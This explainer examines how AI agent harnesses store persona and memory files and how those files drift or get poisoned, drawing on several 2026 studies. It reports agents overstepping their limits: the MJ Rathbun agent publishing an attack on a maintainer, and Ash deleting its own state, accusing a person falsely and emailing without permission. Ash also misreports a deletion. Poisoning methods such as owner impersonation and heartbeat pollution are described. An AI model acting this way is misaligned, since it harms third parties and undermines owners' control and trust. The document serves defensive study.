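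OpenClaw places the shared `USER.md` first and the personal one second, and the personal file takes precedence where their preferences differ. The personal file doesn't override project rules or security policy. If the shared file asks for formal replies and a colleague's personal file asks for casual ones, the agent should be casual in that colleague's sessions. But both files reach the model as text in the same prompt, so the ranking depends on the model applying it.

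### How long should an instruction file be?

Anthropic advises keeping each `CLAUDE.md` under 200 lines because longer files use more context and "reduce adherence". It gives no test results for that number, so the advice is best treated as a rule of thumb. Each rule plausibly has less influence when the file contains more text, but the drift experiments described earlier varied the length of the conversation, so they don't show how quickly adherence falls as the instruction file grows.

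The hard limits are much looser than the advice. At 60 to 80 characters a line, 200 lines are 12,000 to 16,000 characters, somewhat below OpenClaw's default cut-off of 20,000. At launch, Claude Code loads a `CLAUDE.md` of up to 4 MiB, or about 4 million characters, in full. A file of that size would fill most or all of a million-token window before the user typed anything. A file that loads without a truncation warning may therefore still be too long.

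Splitting a long file into imported parts doesn't reduce the amount of text in the model's context, because Claude Code loads the imports along with the file. Moving rules into files that load on demand reduces it, but after compaction those rules are missing until they load again. On-demand loading therefore suits a formatting convention for one type of file better than a prohibition that applies everywhere.

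Claude Code's `/doctor` command proposes cutting directory layouts, dependency lists and other things Claude can work out from the code, while keeping warnings, reasons and unusual conventions. Salle and colleagues' results on compaction suggested the same division for memory blocks.

An operator who needs better evidence than the "200 lines" figure can put the same rule in a short file and a long one, then test each with the same requests, designed to make the agent break the rule. The difference in violations would show whether the extra text matters for that model and rule.

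### Files compared with blocks

Files and Letta-style blocks differ on four points that affect stability.

| | Letta blocks | OpenClaw files | Claude Code files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Every call | Every turn by default, with exceptions for some files | Root `CLAUDE.md` from the start and again after compaction; some others on demand |
| Size limit | Harness refuses an edit that is too long | Harness shortens the text when inserting it | `CLAUDE.md` practically unlimited; only the start of `MEMORY.md` loads |
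| History | None in plain blocks; git in MemFS | Git, if someone makes the commits | The project's git for `CLAUDE.md`; time of the last write for auto memory |
| Write protection | A flag on each block | Sandbox settings or file permissions | Hooks, permission rules or file permissions |

The difference in size limits affects when an error becomes apparent. An edit to a full block fails immediately, while the agent still has the information it was trying to save. An OpenClaw file that is too long still saves normally, and the loss appears on a later turn, possibly to someone who doesn't know about the edit. Claude Code shows a warning after each edit to `MEMORY.md`, which gives auto memory some of the advantage of a block.

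OpenClaw's version history can omit changes. If git is installed, OpenClaw automatically creates a repository for a new workspace, but when changes are committed depends on the user's instructions and habits. If the agent weakens a rule on Monday and reverses the change on Wednesday, and the user commits on Friday, the history will not include the version that was in force for those two days. Letta's MemFS would have recorded both edits.

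Write protection is the largest difference. Cloudflare's Session interface, by contrast, sets access separately for each block of text. A developer makes a block read-only by supplying code that can fetch its contents but not save them. That code can load a `SOUL.md` file from Cloudflare's storage, so the operator can edit the persona without redeploying the agent. For a writable block, the agent gets a tool that replaces or appends text, and the harness enforces a token limit. The prompt also shows the model how full the block is, for example 495 of 1,100 tokens.

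In OpenClaw, an agent can rewrite its persona with the same tools it uses to write a report, because the persona and the report are both files in the same workspace. The operator can protect all the workspace files by putting the agent in a sandbox with read-only access, but OpenClaw then skips the memory flush, in which the agent would have saved notes before compaction.

The operator could instead use operating system permissions to protect only `SOUL.md`. On Linux and macOS, marking the file read-only is not enough, because an agent that can write to the directory can usually delete the file and create a new one with the same name. An agent running under the account that owns the file can also remove the protection.

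OpenClaw also lets a hook, which is code that runs while the harness builds the prompt, replace the workspace files before they reach the model. OpenClaw's example is swapping in a different persona. An operator could instead use the hook to load `SOUL.md` from a protected copy outside the workspace, so the agent's changes to the workspace copy would not affect the prompt. The agent would also need to be sandboxed, since OpenClaw warns that an agent without a sandbox can reach files elsewhere on the machine.

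A Claude Code hook could similarly block any edit to `CLAUDE.md`. It would have to cover terminal commands as well as the editing tools, because a command can also overwrite the file.

### Thirteen agents on a social network

These protections are useful only if the persona file affects behaviour. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured that effect by running thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents. About every 20 minutes, the harness prompted each agent to read the feed, comment on posts and publish a post of its own if it had anything to say. Each agent completed roughly 400 of these sessions.

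One agent was a control with OpenClaw's default files. Four others differed from it only in `SOUL.md` (persona), four only in `AGENTS.md` (rules), and four only in the underlying model. All but those last four ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the lowest and highest agent averages in each group.

| What varied | Words per post or comment | Question marks per 100 sentences | Contradiction phrases per 100 sentences | Communities visited |
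|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona file | 9.3–261.5 | 0–23.4 | 3.2–32.7 | 4–9 |
| Model | 95.6–215.9 | 0–2.6 | 13.6–20.2 | 1–6 |
| Operating rules | 66.2–93.2 | 5.0–18.6 | 4.8–7.0 | 4–11 |
| Nothing (control) | 91.9 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |

The wordiest persona produced 28 times as much text per message as the tersest. The same ratio was 2.3 across models and 1.4 across sets of operating rules. The agents also behaved as their personas specified. The Oracle agent, whose persona was to speak rarely and with certainty, averaged nine words per message and asked no questions. Contrarian, designed to argue, had the highest rates of questions and contradiction phrases.

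Oracle is the encouraging case for the office assistant. With its persona file, it averaged nine words per message, while the same model otherwise wrote about 92. But the prompt that started each session also told the agent to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", so Oracle received a short reminder of its persona some 400 times. Short reminders slowed drift in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the file from the effect of the reminder. The averages also cover the whole week, so they would hide a gradual lengthening of Oracle's messages.

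The comparison between the groups is weaker than the comparison between personas because the persona files directly described how the agents should write, while the altered `AGENTS.md` files covered autonomy and memory. A line in `AGENTS.md` limiting replies to ten words might have worked just as well as Oracle's persona. The small effect of the operating rules on length is therefore no reason to think that models give less weight to `AGENTS.md` than to `SOUL.md`.

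The session prompts also differed between groups. The control and the persona agents received the same prompt, but the rules group's prompt mentioned `AGENTS.md`, and the model group's prompt mentioned neither file. All four agents in the model group used more contradiction phrases than the control, and all four in the rules group used fewer. The different prompts could explain some of that pattern.

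The study ran one agent per condition with no repeat runs, so small differences are impossible to interpret. A 28-fold gap in length is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a three-word gap between the control and one of the rules agents could easily be. The control also had a persona, because OpenClaw's default `SOUL.md` includes instructions to have opinions and skip filler phrases. The study therefore compares personas with each other and can't show how an agent behaves without one.

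In their abstract, Wilson and colleagues call the persona file the dominant influence, but they later conclude that no layer dominates in every respect. Their results support the later conclusion. The persona mattered most for length and tone, but the agent that visited the most communities (eleven) had the default persona, and its operating rules wiped its memory after each session. The choice of model also seems to have affected how many communities an agent visited, although Wilson and colleagues play this down. The agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed in a single community, while the control visited eight.

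Wilson and colleagues gave none of the agents permission to write to its own `SOUL.md`, to keep the personas from changing during the week. Their results therefore apply to persona files that stay as a person wrote them, and OpenClaw's default setup doesn't guarantee that.

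## The MJ Rathbun incident: a persona file the agent could edit

Wilson and colleagues withheld write access to `SOUL.md` because of an incident earlier that year. In February 2026, MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent, submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. After Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected the code, the agent published a 1,100-word blog post attacking him. Shambaugh investigated the incident in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. One of his questions was whether the agent had written its own persona.

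### The agent and its operator

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched it between models from several providers. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific open-source software, schedule its own reminders and blog often about its work.

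The operator supervised the agent with messages of five to ten words. When it told him about a comment on its code, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He says he didn't order the attack or read it before the agent posted it. When the agent reported the bad reaction, he says, he told it only to "act more professional". He left it running for six days after the post and hasn't explained why.

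In an earlier post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from GitHub, the site where it submitted code. The agent worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in, and an apology followed before the 59 hours ended.

### What the persona file contained

The operator released a `SOUL.md` recognisably adapted from OpenClaw's default. It describes the agent as "important" and a "scientific programming God", whereas the default describes it as "becoming someone". The default allows the agent to have opinions, but Rathbun's version instructs it to have strong ones and stop hedging. It also has new entries headed "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Its only "real rule" is against being an asshole or leaking private information, and everything else is "fair game".

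The omissions from Rathbun's file may matter as much as the additions. The default file reproduced by Wilson and colleagues includes advice to be careful with emails, tweets and "anything public", and a reminder that the agent is a guest in someone's life. Rathbun's file has neither passage, although the first covers actions like publishing a blog post that attacks a named person. Their copy of the default comes from an OpenClaw version released in April, so the February default may have been different.

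Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains no tricks for getting around a model's safeguards and no instruction to research or attack anyone. It ends with a note to the agent that the file is "yours to evolve", and it includes a request that the agent tell the user about any change.

### Who wrote the combative lines?

The operator says he doesn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file or changed. The Shamblog doesn't report him saying outright that the agent wrote these or any other lines.

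Some evidence suggests that the agent edited the file itself. The file contained an invitation to edit it, the operator paid little attention, and the agent had spent time reading Moltbook early on. Shambaugh also thinks many of the lines read like AI writing. But the free speech entry, one of the two that the operator can't date, misspells "amendment", and Shambaugh lists it among the lines that sound distinctly human.

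The AI-like style of the other lines is weak evidence too. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) used a persona file modelled on OpenClaw's for an unrelated experiment, and that file contains near-identical sentences about strong opinions, "it depends" and when to swear. Either both files drew on a circulating template, or Cloos and colleagues borrowed from Rathbun's file after its release. If there was a template, neither the agent nor the operator needed to invent those lines.

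The agent's own account is no help. It wrote of the file: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

The simplest alternative is that the operator wrote most of the file himself. The line "Your a scientific programming God!" looks like a person's typing, and he has a motive to play down his part. If he did write it, the file didn't drift, and the agent acted on a persona that he had made combative from the start.

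Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. He doesn't divide the 75% between a file the operator wrote and one the agent edited, and thinks a mixture of the two most likely. He is well informed, but he was also the target. The 59 hours of regular activity make it hard to believe that a human was posing as an agent, but Shambaugh acknowledges that the operator could still have sent a single message telling the agent to retaliate.

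If the agent acted alone, the model's own tendencies must have played some part. The file included the line "Push back when necessary," but no instruction to research a stranger and publish an essay against him. The operator's instructions to blog often and to respond without asking gave the agent a way to publish it. He rotated between models, and the only available activity logs are from GitHub, so outsiders can't tell which model wrote the post. Someone could test the released file and the default one on several models, repeating the same rejection many times, to measure how much the file's wording raises the chance of an attack, though this wouldn't show who wrote that wording.

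The file can't be verified. The operator is anonymous and could have made it up. A second copy appeared on the agent's blog and matches his except for the last several lines, but he had access to that blog, so the copies aren't independent. The file also may not be the text that the model read when it wrote the post, because he released it after the attack, from an agent that had kept running for days. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had asked on The Shamblog for the history of `SOUL.md`, which could have settled this, but he received only one version.

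Wilson and colleagues cite the incident as a documented case of personality drift through self-editing. This is a stronger claim than the evidence supports or Shambaugh himself makes.

### How small edits add up

Self-editing is a risk whether or not it caused this attack. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in OpenClaw. The harness loads the agent's files at the start of a session, the model acts on them, and some of its actions change the files. The next session starts from the changed version, and nothing in this loop restores the original.

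Suppose the office assistant's persona block had stayed writable, and the assistant revised it after various remarks from the staff:

```
Original   Dry and brief. One or two sentences. No pleasantries.
Edit 1     Dry and brief. One or two sentences, more if needed. No pleasantries.
Edit 2     Dry but thorough. No pleasantries.
Edit 3     Thorough. Greet new colleagues by name.
Edit 4     Warm and thorough. Greet everyone by name.
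```

Each edit is a reasonable response to somebody. One colleague wanted more detail, and a new colleague found the assistant curt. Anyone who compared each version only with the previous one would probably approve it, yet the last version is close to the opposite of what the office manager asked for. One edit can also lead to another, because the assistant sees the longer answers that follow the second edit when it next considers a revision.

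A formula in Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, makes the same point with numbers. Menon counts an agent as having kept its identity between times *t* and *t′* if

```
D_KL( B(A, t) ‖ B(A, t′) ) < ε
```

Here *B*(*A*, *t*) is the probability distribution over agent *A*'s responses to given inputs at time *t*. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The operator chooses the limit ε.

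Suppose a hypothetical agent has a 1% chance of answering a rejection with hostility, and each of five edits doubles that chance, to 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and finally 32%. If the only two outcomes are a hostile answer and a civil one, the divergence between consecutive versions never exceeds 0.07, but the divergence between the first version and the last is 0.34. With a limit of 0.1, every edit passes when compared with the version before it, even though the final agent is well over the limit when compared with the first. The check is only useful if the operator always compares the new version with the one originally approved.

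Nobody knows how fast real persona files drift. Wilson and colleagues propose measuring it in a follow-up study, with agents that can write to their own `SOUL.md`. There is better evidence that an agent's notes can mislead its later sessions. Cloos and colleagues ran coding agents on a simulated island for 30 hours, with a fresh session every hour and text files as their only memory. One agent had wrongly recorded that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers.

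Agents sometimes corrected such notes themselves. Another agent had written that a rock could not be placed, later tried anyway, and found that it could. It was able to correct the note because the attempt on the island had a clear result. There is no comparable test for "Don't stand down". An agent that follows the line will get into more arguments, and it could just as easily take those as a reason to keep the line as to drop it.

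### Should an agent revise its own persona?

OpenClaw's default persona is built on the idea that the agent should develop. Wang, Tu and colleagues are mostly concerned with the dangers, but they agree that these agents are useful because they record preferences and learn from interactions. Menon adds that agents can inherit what earlier ones learned. A new agent that starts from an old agent's files immediately has the old agent's lessons and its mistakes.

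The argument against letting an agent edit its persona is that edits make it less predictable. Menon, who wants agents to accumulate experience, also holds that an agent with a stable identity is easier to trust and to align. An operator who has tested a persona has some idea of how the agent will behave, but less with every edit they haven't seen. Wilson and colleagues locked their personas for the narrower purpose of keeping them fixed while comparing them. Their study has no unlocked group, so it can't show how much the lock achieved.

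Much of this dispute goes away once the agent has separate files for users' preferences and for facts. The persona itself may still be wrong for the job, for instance if the whole office comes to hate the dry manner. The office manager can fix that in a minute if she notices it.

The strongest argument for letting an agent edit its persona is that Rathbun's operator would probably never have improved a locked file. But he also didn't keep track of what was in the writable one, which is the strongest argument against it. For an agent that publishes under its own name with nobody watching, locking the file seems better, because a slightly outdated persona does less harm than a new one that no person has read.

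However, locking a persona file also preserves any bad instructions in it. If the operator wrote "Don't stand down" himself, denying the agent write access would have made no difference.

### A lock and a request not to edit

A real lock, such as Letta's read-only flag or a file permission the agent can't change, blocks edits whatever the model tries to do. An instruction in the file not to edit it works only if the model follows it.

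The island agents had the second kind. Their `SOUL.md` ends with a line telling them not to modify it, and Cloos and colleagues say that the agent treats the file as read-only because of this instruction. They don't describe any file permission that enforces it. The system prompt also tells the agents that the files in their workspace are "yours to evolve", which conflicts with the line in `SOUL.md`. An agent in the middle of an argument might have more reason to rewrite its persona than a curious agent stacking blocks.

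Rathbun's file contained a weaker request, to tell the user about changes. The operator is unsure about two of the lines, so either the agent didn't tell him, he missed the message, or he made the changes himself and forgot.

Wang, Tu and colleagues tested a request of this kind on OpenClaw. They instructed the agent to be cautious about changing its identity and memory files and to wait for its owner's approval first. Then they sent it two matched sets of messages, one asking for legitimate updates, such as noting a contact's details, and one asking for harmful changes. Without the instruction, the models made every legitimate edit and, on average, 87% of the harmful ones. With it, the results were:

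| Model | Harmful edits made | Legitimate edits made |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.8% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.2% | 10.0% |

The instruction made the models much more reluctant to edit, but not better at telling harmful edits from legitimate ones. Sonnet 4.5 made a slightly larger share of the harmful edits than of the legitimate ones. All these edits began with somebody's message, so the test doesn't show whether the instruction would restrain an agent that decided on its own to revise its persona.

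### Approval, version history and drift tests

Nearly all the useful updates stopped in the same experiment, but this doesn't show how well human approval works when a person replies. The researchers checked whether the file had changed after the message, so they would have counted an agent that had asked for permission and was still waiting for an answer as having blocked the edit.

Approval is also more dependable when code enforces it. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness whose PermissionBridge component holds back high-risk operations until the user authorises them. PermissionBridge controls the agent's tool use in general, so a developer who wanted it to protect the persona would have to make sure that edits to `SOUL.md` counted as high-risk. The person approving should see the proposed text next to both the original and the current version, because the office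 assistant's four edits would all get through if each were compared only with the current version. Approval also depends on the operator reading the proposed edits, and one who answers "dont ask me" would presumably approve them without reading.

Version history requires less work from the operator when the file changes, but more afterwards. Menon's software, soul.py, keeps the persona and the memory log in plain text files that standard version-control tools can track. With such a history, Rathbun's operator could have shown whether "Don't stand down" was added before or after the attack. He could have shown who added it only if he and the agent had separate names in the version history. Menon reports no test of whether version history helps owners notice drift sooner.

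Both of these safeguards look at the text. Menon also proposes a test that looks at behaviour:

1. Put a fixed set of probe questions to the agent while its persona is known to be good.
2. Reduce the answers to a short code, the baseline hash.
3. Later, ask the same questions again and compute a new hash.
4. Count the positions at which the two hashes differ. If there are more than a set threshold, report drift.

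Li and colleagues used probe questions similarly to measure drift within a conversation. This check compares sessions instead, so in principle it would catch an edit that looks harmless but changes how the agent behaves.

Menon doesn't specify the hash function. An ordinary cryptographic hash would be useless, because changing a single comma in the answers would alter about half of its 256 bits, as many as a complete change of character would. The hash has to give similar codes to similar answers. The threshold also has to allow for the normal variation in a model's wording, which an operator could measure by running the probes several times on an unchanged file. Rathbun's operator would have needed a separate baseline for every model he used.

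The choice of probes matters most. A useful probe would have been to tell Rathbun that a maintainer had just closed its pull request and ask what it would do next. Questions about fixing bugs would probably have revealed nothing alarming. Even with a good probe, an agent may describe a polite reply in a test and do something else when it is unsupervised and has a blog.

The agent also must not be able to edit the baseline. Menon's design stores the identity markers in `IDENTITY_HASH.md`, alongside five files for the persona, memories, procedures, priorities and relationships. Damage to one file is meant to show up as a conflict with the others, but an agent that can write to all six could change them together and leave no conflict to find. This problem is theoretical for now because soul.py includes only the persona and memory files. Menon describes the other four as conceptual and the full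 design as undemonstrated.

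## Changes to memory files by outsiders

People other than an agent's operator can cause changes to its memory. Anyone who can email the agent, message it or publish a page that it reads may get a sentence into a file that the harness loads in every session. A false rule added this way persists just as a legitimate one does, and pinning it would also preserve it through compaction.

A stored entry can also lose its provenance, the record of where it came from. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an outside claim can reappear as the agent's own experience. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) calls this a failure of provenance and adds that it persists after the run in which the untrusted text arrived.

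### Six agents and twenty testers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with email, Discord, file storage and unrestricted use of the command line. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the model Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent was owned by the person who had set it up, but other people could also talk to it by email or on Discord. The agents could edit every file in their workspaces, including their personas and operating instructions.

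The worst damage to an agent's files came from a researcher who posed as Ash's owner. In a channel where Ash had already dealt with the researcher, it noticed that the account's permanent ID was not the owner's and refused to comply. In a new private channel, Ash had none of that history, so it relied on the displayed name and the tone and believed the impostor. It then wiped its memory, tool settings, persona and records of the people it had met, and accepted a new name and a new administrator. After the two weeks, a researcher posed as the owner again, and Ash emailed a false accusation against a named person to its whole contact list.

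Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, so that every session has it. A read-only block would be a good place for it. But the model would still do the checking, so it would be safer for the harness to compare the sender's ID with the owner's before letting a message change a file. Either check works only on a platform that gives accounts a permanent ID.

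In another episode, Ash's memory file contained a link to rules that a non-owner could edit. After the non-owner changed the rules, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the Discord server and sent emails without permission. It also passed the link to Jarvis unprompted. Locking the memory file after the link was added would not have prevented this, and version history would not have shown the changes to the rules, because the file's own text stayed the same. A memory block should therefore contain the approved rules themselves, and the harness should treat linked content as outside text.

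Two milder episodes also involved memory files. Doug and Mira each created a file for a researcher who wasn't their owner, at her request, and added every conversation with her to it without telling their owner. Ash had published a post naming six researchers without their consent, and when one of them objected, it removed the names and related details from `MEMORY.md` and its daily logs. Removing them was arguably right, but Ash did it under pressure from a non-owner. It also claimed that the record was gone while the names were still in the current session's context. When the researcher demanded that it delete the whole memory file, Ash first offered to do so, then refused.

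The agents resisted other attempts. Someone emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be their real owner and alleging that an impostor controlled the owner's accounts. Both refused to switch allegiance. But their check was weak, because they asked for confirmation from the same Discord account that the email said was compromised. A hijacker would have given the same answer, and an owner who had lost the account would have had no way to regain the agents' trust.

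In a separate attempt to browse the agents' configuration files, a non-owner asked two of the agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira about the request, and Mira said it would stop complying. One agent also rejected messages disguised as configuration changes or administrator commands.

Doug and Mira, which ran on Claude, faced different attempts from Ash, which ran on Kimi, and Ash also refused an impostor when it had the relevant history. The episodes therefore don't show that the choice of model explains the difference in their results. They also give no failure rate, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities, not measuring how common they are. Several researchers had failed when posing as the owner before one succeeded, and the paper doesn't list every failed attempt.

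### Clean and altered state compared

*Your Agent, Their Asset* does give rates. Wang and colleagues connected OpenClaw to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files, using their own accounts and Stripe's test mode. They divide an agent's lasting state into three parts:

- **Capability:** skills, which are add-on scripts with their documentation.
- **Identity:** the persona, the operating rules and the user's profile, in `SOUL.md`, `IDENTITY.md`, `AGENTS.md` and `USER.md`.
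- **Knowledge:** learned facts and habits, in `MEMORY.md`.

The tests covered 12 harmful outcomes, such as leaking medical records or issuing unauthorised refunds. For each outcome, the agent ran first with clean state and then with an attempt to alter one of the three parts. The figures show how often the agent took the harmful action without first asking for confirmation.

| Model | Clean state | Capability altered | Identity altered | Knowledge altered |
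|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 57.7% | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 55.4% | 33.1% | 44.2% |

Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model throughout, but its rate still more than tripled whichever part changed.

Half of the knowledge tests put the false fact in `MEMORY.md`, and the other half put it only in the current conversation. Comparing the two halves gives the most direct evidence that models rely on their own memory more than on other text. On average, the agents took the harmful action 91% of the time when the false fact was already in the file and 70% of the time when it was only in the conversation. The gap was widest for Opus 4.6 (80% against 40%) and almost zero for GPT-5.4 (85% against 83%).

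An agent's capability files pose a different problem, because they include scripts that can run without the model reading them. Opus 4.6 acted on only 3% of the harmful instructions in skill documentation but ran the harmful scripts every time. Protecting memory blocks doesn't prevent this. Wang and colleagues recommend measures outside the model, such as running scripts in a sandbox or requiring a person to approve them first.

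The researchers then tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest rates under attack. One added facts about risk to `MEMORY.md`, for example that refunds are irreversible. Another added principles to `AGENTS.md`, such as confirming before acting on external systems. The third was a skill containing a checklist for the agent to follow before any consequential action. The checklist includes the rule that a stored note or an inferred habit isn't enough authority to act.

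| Defence | Clean state | Capability altered | Identity altered | Knowledge altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| Facts in `MEMORY.md` | 8.3% | 76.9% | 36.2% | 35.8% |
| Principles in `AGENTS.md` | 13.3% | 75.4% | 49.2% | 55.0% |
| Checklist, installed only | 16.7% | 83.1% | 76.2% | 71.7% |
| Checklist, loaded at session start | 1.7% | 63.8% | 9.2% | 17.5% |

The last two rows contain the same checklist. When it was only installed, the agent had to decide to open it and generally didn't, even before sensitive operations. A safety rule, like a persona, therefore belongs in text that the harness always loads.

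These results probably overstate how well the defences work. Wang and colleagues counted any pause or request for confirmation as a successful defence, so an agent that stopped to ask about everything would have had a perfect score. This part of the study also included no legitimate tasks, so it didn't measure how often the defences would interrupt them.

### False claims from background reading

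An outsider may not need to contact the agent. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how false claims reached OpenClaw agents through their heartbeat, an automatic background check. By default, the heartbeat runs in the same session as the user's conversation, so whatever the agent reads during the check enters the conversation's context, normally without the user seeing it.

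The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and read posts on a private copy of Moltbook. Zhang and colleagues wrote nine false or misleading posts about software versions, financial products and academic papers, none of which contained instructions to the agent. After some unrelated tasks, the user prompted the agent to save what it had learned, with anything from a casual hint to an explicit request to review the session and update `MEMORY.md`. Zhang and colleagues then tested in a new session whether the post's claim affected the agent's advice.

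| User's request to save | Post read alone: saved | Post read alone: misled later | One post in 20: saved | One post in 20: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Explicit review of the session | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

The right half of the table is closer to ordinary use because the agent browsed a feed in which 19 of the 20 initial posts were harmless. The percentages are consistent with one run for each of the 45 combinations of nine claims and five agent personas. If so, the drop from 18% to 13% is a difference of two runs, which is too small to mean much.

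Despite the encouraging zeros in the top row, a user who never asks the agent to save anything isn't necessarily safe, because OpenClaw's memory flush automatically prompts the agent to save before compaction.

Giving the agent web search during the later task reduced the highest rate of misleading advice from 76% to 42%. In a separate single-session test, where the post appeared to come from a moderator and every comment agreed with it, the claims misled an agent with a bold persona 61% of the time and one with a sceptical persona 17% of the time.

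The study used OpenClaw's version of 24 January 2026. A later update removes from the session's transcript any heartbeat turns that found nothing to report, so current rates may be lower. Zhang and colleagues argue that the risk remains as long as background reading and conversation share a context. They propose running the heartbeat in an isolated context but didn't test this. With isolation, the agent could no longer draw freely on its background reading when the user later asked about it.

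### The cost of blocking every edit

Stopping an agent from writing to its memory can keep out false entries from outsiders, but it also blocks useful edits. When Wang and colleagues asked the agent to wait for its owner's approval before editing its memory, the request prevented nearly all edits, including nearly all the useful ones.

The models held back both kinds because a harmful note can look like a useful one. "The accountant's new address is …" is helpful if the accountant has changed addresses and dangerous if somebody made it up, and the wording doesn't show which is the case. A model that can't tell must either accept both or refuse both. If the office assistant refused both, it would never record that the meeting room seats eight, and after the company moved, it would keep giving out the old address.

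Locking only the persona and rules blocks, and leaving the company block open for learned facts, should avoid much of this loss, since few useful notes belong in the locked blocks. Wang and colleagues protected the identity files and `MEMORY.md` together, so their experiment doesn't show how much learning would survive this narrower lock.

But locking the persona doesn't make the agent's actions safe. Altering the agent's knowledge led to harmful actions 74% of the time on average, compared with 64% for altering its identity. An agent whose persona is unchanged can still send a confidential file to the wrong person because of a false fact in its memory.

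The identity category also mixes persona with facts. It includes `USER.md`, which contains contacts and preferences that the agent needs to update. One of the study's attacks worked by adding a false trusted destination to that file.

### Write permissions and recorded origins

A harness can instead decide what to accept by looking at who is asking. In the office assistant's case, the permissions might look like this:

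| Block | Who can change it | What happens to a claim in an outside email |
|---|---|---|
| Persona and rules | The manager, on a settings page | The harness rejects the edit |
| Company | The assistant, when a member of staff supplies the fact | The harness stores the claim separately, with its source |
| Staff preferences | The assistant, for the person it is talking to | The harness rejects the edit |

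These permissions are useful only if the harness correctly identifies the speaker. If it had accepted a display name as proof of identity, Ash's impostor would have had the owner's permissions. Restricting changes this way also slows legitimate ones, because a colleague who spots a mistake in the rules has to go to the manager.

The separate list in the middle row depends on the harness recording each entry's origin. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory system that stores four fields for this: the agent that created the entry, the interface it came through, a trust score for that agent at the time, and a history of modifications. An operator can use these fields to find everything a compromised agent wrote. The fields may be less useful against a false claim from a web page, because if a trusted agent writes the claim down, the creator field contains that agent's name.

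*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) addresses this gap by keeping a label of origin attached to information when it is summarised or processed. The harness assigns the label based on the channel the text arrived through, never on the text itself. Information from the user or a trusted tool can support an action such as a payment, while outside content can't. If the agent summarises a web page, the summary still counts as outside content, and so does the output of a trusted tool that received outside content as input.

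An action that relies on outside content can go ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant detail or the user authorises that particular action. The authorisation works once and becomes invalid if the details change.

Suppose someone emails the office assistant that the accountant has a new address. The assistant saves the address to memory, and the harness labels it as outside content. When the manager next asks the assistant to send the accountant the year's figures, the harness holds the message until she confirms the address. The check takes her a minute and keeps the figures from being sent if the address is false.

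Louck reports that, in tests on eight models, attacks that disguised an entry's origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences but never against this design. The design also completed all the legitimate tasks. Louck built both the defence and the benchmark, so an independent test would be valuable. The program used for the formal proof checked every possible state, but only for a small model with three memory entries and at most two sessions. Extending the proof to larger systems relies partly on an argument made by hand. The guarantee also assumes the origin labels are correct.

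The design controls actions, so it offers little protection for a persona. Outside content can still influence what the agent says. For example, a stored note that staff like long, friendly answers could make the office assistant chatty without triggering any check. Restricting who can write to the persona block protects it better.

Origin records can also reduce the burden of human approval. If the assistant saved 20 notes a day and the manager had to approve each one, she would soon stop reading them. With origins recorded, the harness would need her approval only when an action depended on information from outside, which might happen a few times a month in a small office.

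## Key facts that go out of date or are rewritten away

A memory block can become wrong without an attacker. For example, a deadline may move while the old date stays in the block, or the agent may leave something out when it tidies its notes. Write permissions and origin records don't catch either failure, because the entry came from a trusted source and the agent was allowed to edit it.

### When memory is worse than no memory

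In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when stored facts stop being true. In each run, an agent chose a tool for each of 160 tasks. It could see the task type but not which tool the test currently accepted. At first one choice kept working, and an agent with memory recorded it. In a later 40-task phase called full reversal, the accepted tool changed without warning.

| Type of memory | Success during full reversal |
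|---|---|
| None | 30.9% |
| Append-only: keeps every entry in use | 21.0% |
| Last-write-wins: a new entry replaces the old one | 21.0% |
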